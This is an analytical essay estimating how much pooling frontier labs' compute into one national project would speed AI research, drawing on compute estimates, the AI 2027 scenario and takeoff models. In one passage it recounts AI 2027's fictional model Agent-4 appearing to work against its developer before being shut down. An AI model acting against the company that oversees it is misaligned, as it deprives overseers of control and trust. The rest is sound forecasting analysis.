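# How much pooling frontier labs' compute would speed up AI research

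## What pooling the labs' compute would change

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Five of them probably have more computing power (compute) than any other AI developer: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They compete, and each decides how to use its own compute.

Under some plans for governing AI, a government would merge several labs into one national project, which would take over their compute and perhaps their staff. People argue about such a merger on grounds such as safety, espionage and the concentration of power, and most of these arguments depend partly on how much the merger would speed up AI research. The merged project might have two and a half or four and a half times as much compute as the leading lab had before, but its research wouldn't necessarily speed up by the same factor.

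### What a lab does with its compute

The final training runs that produce a lab's released models seem to be a small part of its work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to those final runs. For two much smaller Chinese companies, they estimate shares of 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the actual computation is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do.

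Much of the rest is experiment compute, which labs use to test ideas for better training methods. A lab trains small models with and without a new method, compares them, and repeats the test at a larger scale if the new method does better. Labs also generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. Shortly before a final run, they do "derisking runs", a kind of rehearsal. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, counts these separately from the final run. The compute used for the final run is called training compute.

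A newer use of compute is running AI agents that do some of the research, including writing code, launching experiments and reading the results. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), though code is only part of research. Agents may need less compute than the experiments they run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company in 2027 will use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, 20% for synthetic data and 35% for experiments. If that is roughly right, experiments would use more of a merged project's compute than agents would.

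Labs also use compute to serve customers, and the share that goes to this differs a good deal between labs. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers and at least about 66% on training, research and its own use of Claude.

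The split matters because a lab can change it. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource across all these uses. A lab with OpenAI's split could come close to doubling its research compute without merging if it stopped serving customers, though it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips. So part of any large gain in research compute credited to a merged project may come from no longer serving customers rather than from pooling.

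### How research becomes capability

Labs get better models by using more training compute or better methods. Software efficiency is how much capability current methods get from each unit of training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of better filtering of training data, which can let a lab reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute.

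Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and it is a rough measure of how capable a model is. If a lab quadruples the compute in its final training run while its researchers double software efficiency, effective compute rises eightfold. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with eight times the original compute and the old methods. This eightfold increase is three doublings, two from training compute and one from software efficiency.

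Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published by Open Philanthropy, estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them. His best guess was that this would require a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, or four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight plausible. At half an order of magnitude a year, his figure without any help from AI itself, the increase would take eight years. In the full model, where AI speeds up research as it improves, the same best guesses give about five. The model has gaps, such as leaving out training data as a separate input, but it implies that a merger would have to narrow the remaining gap in effective compute or make effective compute grow faster to bring the date forward.

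The speed of software progress depends on research effort, the combined input of researchers, AI agents and experiment compute that raises software efficiency. Modellers disagree about how to combine these inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) counts only experiment compute in its main model because it assumes that compute, not labour, is the bottleneck. Davidson's model, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes it, also includes the compute that runs AI workers and the share of research tasks that AI can do. If researchers' labour matters too, a merger that adds only chips would speed up research less than if experiment compute were the only input, because it would leave the amount of human labour unchanged.

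### A merger moves chips and makes none

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five labs used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. OpenAI used the most, at about 1.74 million, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million, Anthropic with 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs with just under 1 million and SpaceXAI with about 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may well have used more than OpenAI.

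If the central estimates are right, all five together had about 6.1 million, or three and a half times what OpenAI had. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together had about 2.6 times as much as OpenAI alone. These totals include the compute that serves customers.

Pooling would bring the labs' existing compute into one project without adding to the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at that time. Merging all five labs would have raised the leading project's share from about 11% to about 38%. The labs already trade compute on a smaller scale. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, some 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

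The five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so merging them would probably leave out most of it. The rest ran recommendation systems, cloud services, smaller developers' models and other workloads. More than 70% of the world total is in the United States, according to Epoch AI figures in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). The US government could therefore create a larger pool by including compute from outside the labs, but that would take compute from other parts of the economy.

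Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, a factor of four and a half. Merging all five labs at the end of 2025 would have multiplied the compute of OpenAI, the leader, by less than it had just achieved by renting more chips. A merger would also be a one-time gain, and growth after it would be more constrained. OpenAI could grow faster in 2025 than the world's stock of compute, which roughly tripled, because its share was small. A project that starts with 38% of the world's compute has much less room to keep growing faster than the total.

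### Pool, speed, date and lead

Arguments about a merger tend to conflate four quantities. The pool is how much compute the merged project controls. Research speed is how fast its software efficiency improves. The date is when it reaches a given capability, and the lead is how long after that a rival reaches the same capability.

This example uses made-up numbers. Suppose the leading lab needs to raise its software efficiency eightfold to reach some capability, with training compute held fixed. Its efficiency doubles every four months, so it will get there in month 12, and a rival abroad will get there in month 18. A government then doubles the lab's compute through a merger. Research doesn't speed up for the first three months, because engineers have to move work between different kinds of chips and the staff have to settle who does what. After that, research goes faster, and the question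 is by how much.

| Case | Research speed after month 3 | Project arrives | Rival arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 1× | month 12 | month 18 | 6 months |
| Pool doubles, speed doubles | 2× | month 7.5 | month 18 | 10.5 months |
| Pool doubles, speed rises by half | 1.5× | month 9 | month 18 | 9 months |
| The same, and the rival merges its labs too | 1.5× | month 9 | month 13 | 4 months |

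Even if doubling the compute doubles research speed, the time to reach the capability falls by less than half, because the first three months pass at the old pace. If speed rises by only half, doubling the compute saves three months out of twelve. In the last row, the project reaches the capability earlier than it would have without a merger, but its lead shrinks.

Pooling compute might not lengthen the West's lead over China, even if it speeds up Western research. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, grants that pooling all Western compute would by itself speed up development. It then lists reasons why the lead might not grow: China might centralise in response, and might do it more efficiently; a single project would probably be more bureaucratic; fewer projects might mean less innovation;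 and China might try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought doesn't claim to know the net effect, and anyone who infers a longer lead from pooled compute alone is assuming that these effects wouldn't cancel out the speedup.

The table leaves out one benefit of merging, which is that the project could put more compute into its final training run. Effective compute would rise in proportion. This would shorten the distance once but wouldn't speed up research afterwards. Labs can already get part of this benefit without merging. Final runs use a small part of research compute, and according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the labs' total compute has kept growing while their training runs have not kept pace. A lab that wanted a much larger run could often free up enough of its own chips by running fewer experiments.

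People disagree most about how much the pooled compute would speed up research. One view is that speed rises roughly in proportion to compute, so a project with four and a half times the compute would do a year's research in under three months. This is the simplest assumption for a scenario that includes a merger, as AI 2027 does. Another view is that speed rises by much less, and the same project might still need most of a year.

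The case for the lower answer rests mainly on three mechanisms. The first is a parallelization penalty, which Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls "stepping on toes": the more research a project runs in parallel, the less each addition contributes. The second is serial time, since some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra chips do not shorten that sequence. The third is duplicated effort. Rival labs work on many of the same problems and pick up one another's ideas, so the leading lab already gets part of what a merger would bring it.

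## The compute multiple and how scenarios use it

The compute multiple, m, is the merged project's usable compute divided by the leading lab's compute before the merger. If the leading lab had a million chips and the project can use two and a half million of the same kind, m is 2.5. We can also calculate m from shares of the world's compute, because a merger doesn't change the world total. If the leading lab had 20% and the project can use 50%, m is again 2.5.

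The simplest argument from this multiple to faster research has three premises:

1. The pool is m times as large as the leading lab's compute.
2. The project can use the whole pool for research.
3. Research speed is proportional to compute.

If all three are true, a project with m = 2.5 does a year's research in just under five months. Another version of the argument treats the gain as a fixed number of months. The leading lab's compute is growing quickly, so it would eventually reach the pooled amount without a merger, and merging gets it there that many months sooner.

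The multiple of 2.5 comes from AI 2027, and 4.5 is the middle of a range that Epoch AI has estimated.

### The merger in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American lab that leads the field, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. The White House worries about losing America's lead and draws up a contingency plan to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. It would do this under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over private industry for national defence.

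The story later splits into two endings, and the merger happens in the one where OpenBrain slows down. Its most advanced model, Agent-4, appears to be working against the company, so OpenBrain shuts it down and builds a safer but weaker one. DeepCent catches up in the meantime. In November 2027 the president uses the Act to close the most advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and to sell OpenBrain most of their compute. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, so m = 2.5.

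According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes on the scenario, the heads of the five companies cooperate, bring no lawsuits and accept nominal payments for their compute. In return, they and much of their staff join the new project. The project therefore gains researchers as well as chips, and the researchers would account for part of any speedup in the story.

According to the notes, American companies have 70% of world compute, but OpenBrain gets only 50%, because the rest of the American compute is in small clusters, runs critical applications, or would be too hard to gather and secure. With all American compute the multiple would have been 3.5, so the 2.5 figure already excludes a good deal of compute as unusable.

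The merger multiplies OpenBrain's compute advantage over China by the same factor, from twice DeepCent's compute in August to five times in December.

### What the scenario implies about speed

Two passages are consistent with research speed being proportional to compute. An appendix discusses how the United States and China might verify a treaty under which both switch off their AI chips. Each side would expect the other to hide some chips, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a cluster with 5% of the former compute could do research only roughly 5% as fast. In the passage on August 2027, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and moves at half its pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit".

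Neither passage is enough to support a general rule. The 5% figure is a passing estimate in a discussion of cheating, and it concerns a very large cut in compute. Research might slow in proportion when a lab loses nearly all its chips, but speed up by much less than 2.5 times when the lab gets 2.5 times as many. The August comparison reflects differences in model quality as well as compute, because DeepCent is using Agent-2, which China stole in February, while OpenBrain has the more capable Agent-3.

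AI 2027's account of events after the merger does not fit well with research speed being proportional to compute. By February 2028 OpenBrain has far more compute than DeepCent, yet it only "slowly gains a lead". OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. A progress multiplier is the number of weeks a company would need, without help from AI, to make the algorithmic progress it now makes in one week. If five times the compute meant five times the speed, we would expect the gap to be much larger.

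These multipliers don't isolate the effect of compute. Each one compares a company with itself, so it leaves out any advantage that extra chips would give OpenBrain even without AI researchers. OpenBrain may therefore be more than a third faster. On the other hand, American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40% at this point, which would help OpenBrain even without the merger.

Comparing OpenBrain before and after the merger doesn't isolate the effect of pooling compute either. In November its safer model speeds up research 20-fold, and by February a successor speeds it up 200-fold. Most of that tenfold rise must come from better models, since compute grew only 2.5-fold. In the ending with the merger, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the ending where OpenBrain races ahead, because OpenBrain first spends time making its models safer.

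Compute still limits progress in the story. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they don't have enough compute for their experiments. Kokotajlo and colleagues also suggest that brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of compute, but no longer can when AIs do all the research on both sides. Both points are reasons to expect a merger to help, but we can't use them to estimate how much.

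Scenario co-author Eli Lifland discusses the forecasts in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He explains that the team did much of the compute forecasting early and put the results more or less directly into the scenario. They could adjust the compute figures a bit without changing much else. Changing the pace of AI progress would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes to it, and their forecasts of that pace serve mainly to explain their reasoning. It therefore seems unlikely that they calculated the story's dates from the size of the merger.

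### The Chinese merger

China merges its labs more than a year before the United States does. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research, and the best researchers gradually join a collective that DeepCent leads. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute and more than 80% of new chips.

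The companies share ideas first. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the companies take until the end of the year to share model weights and divide tasks between their data centres, because they are mostly busy finishing their current work. One data centre might then train a new model while another produces synthetic data and another runs experiments.

If the American merger took as long, the project would not fully share its compute until about May 2028, a month after OpenBrain builds superintelligence. The American project might move faster because it would have much better AI to help with the transition. But in the scenario OpenBrain gets its fivefold advantage within a month, and anyone who uses the multiple of 2.5 is also making that assumption.

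China catches up mainly by stealing Agent-2. The Chinese merger doesn't close the gap by itself, and China continues to fall behind in algorithms because its models are weaker. In August 2027, after about a year of centralisation, 60% of China's compute is at one protected site, and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere for less sensitive work. Together that is about three quarters of the total, close to the five sevenths of American compute that OpenBrain ends up with.

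### Epoch AI's estimate

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) asked how large a training run an American national project could carry out by the end of 2027. In their scenario, the government starts the project, pools the private sector's AI compute, and spends a share of GDP similar to what the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme spent at its peak. Apollo's peak spending was about 0.8% of American GDP, which would now be about $244 billion a year.

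They estimated the size of the run in two ways. In the first, they assumed the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of the money buys hardware, and each year's chips do 1.3 times as much computation per dollar as the previous year's. If all this hardware trained one model for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed, using lower-precision arithmetic that doubles the peak, the run would use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP).

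For the second, they projected Nvidia's sales to American companies and estimated a total of about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. They think this would put AI scaling about two years ahead of schedule.

They estimate that pooling compute under one organisation would have a smaller effect on its own. It would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five and bring scaling forward by about a year. This assumes that the project puts the same fraction of its compute into its largest run as before, and that the government can't speed up the energy supply.

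Extra money doesn't seem to be the main reason for the difference between one year and two. Berg and Ho point out that Apollo-scale spending is roughly what they expected American companies to spend on Nvidia's AI hardware anyway. But their larger estimate assumes that every chip is used for a single run, whereas labs normally use only a small part of their compute for final training runs. It is therefore an estimate of how large a model the project could train, not of how fast its research would go.

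Private spending has also overtaken the Apollo benchmark. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion this year. That is a little over 2% of GDP and 2.7 times Berg and Ho's Apollo figure. If a government replaced this spending with its own at the Apollo rate, the build-out would slow.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already described a merger in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, which Western labs would join more or less voluntarily. He argues for the project mostly on the grounds of security and who should command such powerful systems. Using newer data, Berg and Ho found that a data centre of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he had estimated. When compute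 grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so this revision alone is larger than the whole effect they attribute to pooling.

### From a multiple to months

The conversion from a multiple to a gain in time is simple. Suppose the leading lab's compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years without a merger, it has g^t times as much compute as it has now. It matches the merged project when g^t = m, so the merger brings that amount of compute forward by

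time gained (in years) = ln m / ln g

Berg and Ho use fourfold growth a year as their baseline. At that rate, a multiple of 4.5 equals 13 months of growth and a multiple of 2.5 equals 8. Their range of four to five gives 12 to 14 months, which matches their estimate of "about a year".

The answer depends a good deal on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth in the leading lab's compute | m = 2.5 | m = 4.5 |
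|---|---|---|
| 2× | 16 months | 26 months |
| 3× | 10 months | 16 months |
| 4× | 8 months | 13 months |
| 4.5× | 7 months | 12 months |

A merger saves more time when compute is growing slowly, because the leading lab would take longer to reach the pooled amount on its own. The last row uses the rate at which OpenAI's compute grew in 2025. At that rate, even the larger merger gives the leader only the compute it would have had a year later without merging.

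The formula assumes that the merged project's compute grows as fast as the leading lab's would have. This probably overestimates its growth, since a project that already has much of the world's compute can't easily grow its compute faster than the world total grows. Suppose the leading lab would have quadrupled its compute every year, while the merged project only triples it. The lab would reach sixteen times its present compute in two years. A project that starts with m = 4.5 would get there 10 months earlier, instead of the 13 months the formula gives, and one that starts with m = 2.5 would get there less than 4 months earlier instead of 8.

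Bringing compute forward is different from bringing a capability forward. An m of 4.5 brings compute forward by 13 months, but a capability that is a year away can't arrive 13 months sooner, because that would be before the merger. Over those 13 months the leading lab would also have improved its software, whereas the merged project gets the compute early and has to use the software available at the time.

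Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. If that is right and the merger doesn't speed up research, a training run m times larger brings a capability forward by only half as much as the formula gives. That is about 6.5 months for m = 4.5 and 4 months for m = 2.5. Any further gain has to come from faster research, and Berg and Ho warn that scaling up experiments and rehearsal runs takes time.

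The two versions of the argument can therefore give very different answers for the same merger. If the remaining research would take the leading lab three years, and speed is proportional to compute, a multiple of 4.5 saves 28 months and a multiple of 2.5 saves almost 22. The formula gives 13 and 8 months, regardless of how much research remains.

### The multiple on recent figures

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, when OpenAI had the most compute, can be used to check how large the pool would be. Amounts given in millions are H100-equivalents.

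| Pool | Leading lab before | Merged project | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, American compute that is easy to integrate | 20% of world | 50% of world | 2.5 |
| The same scenario, all American compute | 20% of world | 70% of world | 3.5 |
| Berg and Ho, pooling alone | not given | not given | 4 to 5 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 4.5 million | 2.6 |
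| All five labs, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 6.1 million | 3.5 |
| Half of the world's compute, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 8 million | 4.6 |

A merger of the five labs falls between the two examples. To reach a compute multiple of 4.5, the project would need about 7.8 million H100-equivalents, which is 1.7 million more than the five labs had.

The real leader also had a smaller share of the world's compute than OpenBrain, with about 11% at the end of 2025 against OpenBrain's 20% in 2027. This is why half of the world's compute gives a multiple of 2.5 in the scenario and 4.6 on the real figures. A scenario that assumes a larger share for the leader will show a smaller gain from the same pool.

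The multiple also depends on how much compute Google DeepMind has, which is uncertain. If it had 2.5 million H100-equivalents, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would be the leader and the multiple for all five labs would fall to 2.8. The multiple is higher when measured against a lab with less compute. If the government built the project around Anthropic, the project would have about five times as much compute as Anthropic had before. The country's best research wouldn't necessarily go five times faster, because OpenAI and DeepMind already had more compute than Anthropic.

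These figures are more than nine months old, and the labs' shares can change quickly. If OpenAI rather than Anthropic had rented SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, the multiple for a five-lab merger would have fallen from 3.5 to 3.0, because the leader gains less from a merger when it already rents more of its rivals' compute.

### Compute that serves customers

The multiple for research can differ from the multiple for total compute. If the leading lab uses a fraction r of its compute for research, and the merged project uses a fraction R, then

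research multiple = m × R / r

If a merger of the five labs kept OpenAI's roughly even split between research and customers, research compute would grow 3.5-fold, the same as total compute. If the merged project used two thirds of its compute for research, close to Anthropic's share in the first half of 2026, the research multiple would be about 4.7. If the project stopped serving customers altogether, the multiple would be 7.

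Dropping customers, which OpenAI could do without a merger, accounts for a factor of two in that sevenfold increase, and pooling accounts for only 3.5. A lab that already uses two thirds of its compute for research would gain a factor of at most 1.5 by dropping everything else. A fair estimate of what a merger adds should compare the project with a leading lab that uses its compute in the same way.

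The same is true of how a lab divides its research compute. In June 2027 OpenBrain uses 25% of its compute for experiments and 6% to run its AI researchers. Raising the 25% to 50% would double its experiment compute, which is most of what it would gain from a merger with m = 2.5. But it would have to take that compute from training, synthetic data or customers, and those uses might well be worth more than the extra experiments. In a merger the leading lab avoids this trade-off, but the trailing labs have to give up whatever they were doing with their chips, including their own experiments.

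### Whether the chips can work together

The project should be able to use more of the pooled compute for experiments than for a single giant training run. Training one very large model splits the calculation across many thousands of chips that exchange results at every step, so slow chips or slow connections delay the whole run. Most experiments are much smaller, so the project can run them separately at different sites and only has to bring the results together.

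Distance may not be a serious obstacle even for large runs. AI 2027 supposes that at the end of 2025, OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100-equivalents in campuses across the country, and that fibre cables worth billions of dollars let the campuses work almost as if they were next door to each other. But OpenBrain planned its network as a single system, whereas a merged project would inherit sites that rival companies designed separately. It might have to lay new cables before it could train a model across those sites.

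Moving all the chips to one place would be much harder. Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million H100-equivalents they consider would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think a national project could find this much power, partly because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027. A merger of existing labs could avoid the problem by leaving the chips where they already have power.

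Differences between chips are probably a bigger obstacle. The labs use Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and software written for one kind often needs a lot of work before it runs well on another. Berg and Ho estimate that TPUs made up around a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. If the project couldn't use any of Google DeepMind's compute at first, the multiple for the five labs would fall from 3.5 to 2.6.

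DeepCent has this problem in AI 2027. It has several kinds of chips that are hard to connect efficiently, some of them can't use Nvidia's software, and its training code is slower and fails more often. Agent-2 helps fix most of this within about a month, and DeepCent then gets nearly as much out of its chips as American labs do. A project without such capable AI engineers might need much longer. Still, Anthropic already uses all three kinds of American chip, so a lab can learn to work with a mixture.

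Security could also keep some compute out of the pool. A national project would probably want to protect its models from foreign spies, and some sites would be hard to secure well enough. This is one reason OpenBrain can't use all American compute. Security can also slow down the sites that do join. After the theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain closes most of its data centres' outside connections, but it has to keep the fast links between its training sites, so it adds monitoring and encryption to them.

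On the figures for the end of 2025, the four trailing labs together had about 2.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. The merged project would have a multiple of 2.5 if it could use about 60% of their compute, which seems plausible for the first months after a merger. A multiple of 4.5 would require all of their compute and a good deal of compute from outside the labs, or else a shift from serving customers to research.

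## Why twice the research input gives less than twice the progress

Doubling every input to research might not double progress, because two identical research teams could make the same discoveries, and a second copy of a discovery adds almost nothing. In manufacturing, by contrast, two identical factories make twice as many goods as one. Trammell (2026) makes this argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

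Takeoff models, which forecast how fast AI will improve as it takes over more of the research, usually represent these diminishing returns with an exponent on research input. A merger's effect on research speed depends heavily on that exponent, and the evidence for any particular value is weak.

### The exponent and the equation around it

The exponent comes from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that model, the flow of new ideas depends on the number of researchers raised to a power, λ. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the flow only about 1.4 times. This shortfall is called the "stepping on toes" effect. AI modellers often call λ the parallelization penalty, although a higher λ means a smaller penalty.

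Two models of AI progress apply a version of Jones's equation to software: Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates how AI automation would affect the economy, and Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software. Both also put a ceiling on how good software can get. Without the ceiling, the equation is

growth rate of software efficiency = a × R^λ / S^β

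where:

- R is research effort.
- S is the current level of software efficiency.
- λ says how strongly progress responds to extra research effort at a given moment.
- β says how much harder the next improvement becomes as software efficiency grows.
- a is a constant, which the modellers choose so that the equation gives the growth rate they observe today.

On the day of the merger, R becomes m times larger and nothing else in the equation changes, so research speeds up by a factor of m^λ. With λ = 0.7, research becomes 1.9 times as fast if m is 2.5 and 2.9 times as fast if m is 4.5. With λ = 0.4, it becomes 1.4 and 1.8 times as fast, respectively.

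The project with m = 4.5 needs a little over four months to do a year's research if λ = 0.7, and six and a half months if λ = 0.4. Larger mergers fall further short of proportional speed. At λ = 0.7, the project with m = 2.5 reaches 76% of proportional speed, and the project with m = 4.5 reaches 64%.

These figures assume that all of research effort grows m-fold, researchers included, and not just the chips.

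### Why β is not a second penalty on the merger

Rising difficulty does not further reduce the benefit of a merger for the time it takes to reach a given capability, even though a faster project runs into hard problems sooner. This holds at least if research effort is otherwise constant.

Suppose the leading lab's software efficiency doubles in the next four months and the lab needs three doublings. Take λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, which are close to the values Epoch AI uses for research labour. Each doubling then takes about a quarter longer than the one before.

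| Months needed for | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 15.2 |
| m = 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| m = 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 8.3 |

The merger shortens every doubling time by the same factor, 1.4 or 1.8. A higher β would lengthen the doubling times in every row, but it wouldn't change the ratios between them.

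β does change how the project compares with an unmerged lab on a given date. When the project with m = 2.5 finishes its third doubling, in month 11, its software is improving only about 1.2 times as fast as the unmerged lab's would be at that time. The project is still progressing 1.4 times as fast as the lab would at the same level of software, but it has already used up the easier ideas. Comparing the two growth rates in month 11 would therefore understate the merger's effect.

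### The values modellers use

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson writes that doubling the amount of research talent less than doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate effort and some work is hard to do in parallel. His Full Takeoff Model includes a penalty for this reason. He adds that new talent may take years to contribute at the frontier.

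In *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, Trent Kannegieter tested how much the exponent λ affects Davidson's dates. With λ = 0.7, AI reaches full automation in 2040 on Davidson's best-guess settings and in 2027 on his aggressive ones. Lowering λ to 0.1 delays this by five years on the best-guess settings, two years on the aggressive ones, and more than five years on the conservative ones.

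That is a surprisingly small effect for such a drastic change, since at λ = 0.1 a project with 4.5 times the research effort would go only 16% faster. But research is not the only source of progress in the model. The Open Philanthropy summary breaks growth in effective compute into better software, cheaper chips and higher spending on the largest training run, and higher spending needs no new ideas. We therefore can't use the dates to judge how sensitive a merger's benefit is to λ, because if a merger multiplies only research effort, its whole benefit depends on λ.

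The dates also depend on other assumptions. Davidson's median estimate was that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ floating-point operations with 2020 methods. He calls this "pretty large" and says lower requirements would make takeoff significantly faster.

Davidson and Tom Houlden's Forethought model uses λ = 0.6. They say they are "not aware of good evidence" about λ's value and refer readers to the discussion of the penalty in Davidson's earlier model. The 0.6 and the 0.7 therefore shouldn't count as independent estimates.

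Their research effort has two parts, cognitive labour L and experiment compute C:

R = L^α × C^(1−α), with α = 0.5

If a merger multiplies both labour and compute by m, research becomes m^0.6 times as fast. If it multiplies only compute, the exponent is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and even the larger merger makes research only 1.6 times as fast. This formula makes the large assumption that labour and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree.

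In the same paper, Davidson and Houlden use λ differently to estimate how much faster research would go if AI replaced every human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They apply the penalty only to the number of researchers. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up research 2.8 times, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times, for a combined speedup of about 15 times. Faster thinking avoids the penalty because the work doesn't have to be divided among more people.

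In this calculation, the penalty doesn't apply to experiment compute either. That doesn't affect Forethought's simulations, which hold compute constant, but it matters considerably for a merger, which mainly changes compute. If the penalty applies only to labour, extra compute has an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the larger merger's chips alone would speed up research 2.1 times.

It isn't obvious which version is better. A project with many more chips will probably duplicate some experiments and test some less promising ideas, which is a reason to apply the penalty to compute. But it can also use the chips to run each experiment at a larger scale, which doesn't require dividing the research into more pieces. The right answer may well be somewhere between the two versions.

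Epoch AI's *GATE* uses a much lower exponent, 0.14, mainly because its input is money. It starts from λ = 0.4, which Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated for human labour on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. It then multiplies this by 0.35, because doubling the budget would buy only about 27% more labour.

The parameter table in the model's documentation contains an error here, giving a default of 0.0625 that falls outside the stated range of 0.14 to 1. The default and the lower bound were probably swapped. Multiplying the low-end values in the text, 0.25 for labour and 0.25 for the effect of money, gives 0.0625, and Epoch AI uses 0.14 to calculate another parameter in the same table.

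Epoch AI's 0.4 figure is the more relevant one for a merger. A lab that grows by spending money has to hire from a limited supply of good researchers. A merger brings together researchers who already work at the frontier and chips that are already running, so the 0.35 figure doesn't apply.

| Model and assumption | Exponent | m = 2.5 | m = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, with Kannegieter's starting value | 0.7 | 1.9× | 2.9× |
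| Forethought, labour and compute both grow | 0.6 | 1.7× | 2.5× |
| Forethought, only compute grows | 0.3 | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| Forethought with the penalty on labour alone, both grow | 0.8 | 2.1× | 3.3× |
| Forethought with the penalty on labour alone, only compute grows | 0.5 | 1.6× | 2.1× |
| GATE, the labour figure | 0.4 | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| GATE, the figure for dollars | 0.14 | 1.1× | 1.2× |

Borrowing an exponent from GATE has a further problem. In GATE, R is the whole world's spending on software research, not one lab's effort. Epoch AI puts this spending at about $5 billion a year by assuming 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. A merger leaves that total unchanged, so it would have no effect in GATE, whatever the value of λ.

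The m^λ calculation assumes the opposite, that the leading lab's progress depends only on its own effort. Since labs do learn from one another, the speedup should fall between none and m^λ, unless merging also makes the research better organised.

### Why λ matters less to Forethought than to a merger

Davidson and Houlden describe the penalty as one of their less important parameters. They mostly want to know whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI does all the research. At that point better software means more AI labour, and more labour means faster research, while β pushes the other way. Which of these effects wins depends on

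r = λα / β

If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last. The median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

They estimate r directly from how much software has improved as the research workforce has grown, so a different λ changes the β they infer but not r. This means λ affects how quickly progress accelerates, but not whether it does. For example, if r is 2.5 and λα is 0.3, the pace of progress doubles after about five and a half doublings of software. It takes about eleven doublings if λα is 0.15, the low end of their range, and about three if λα is 0.6.

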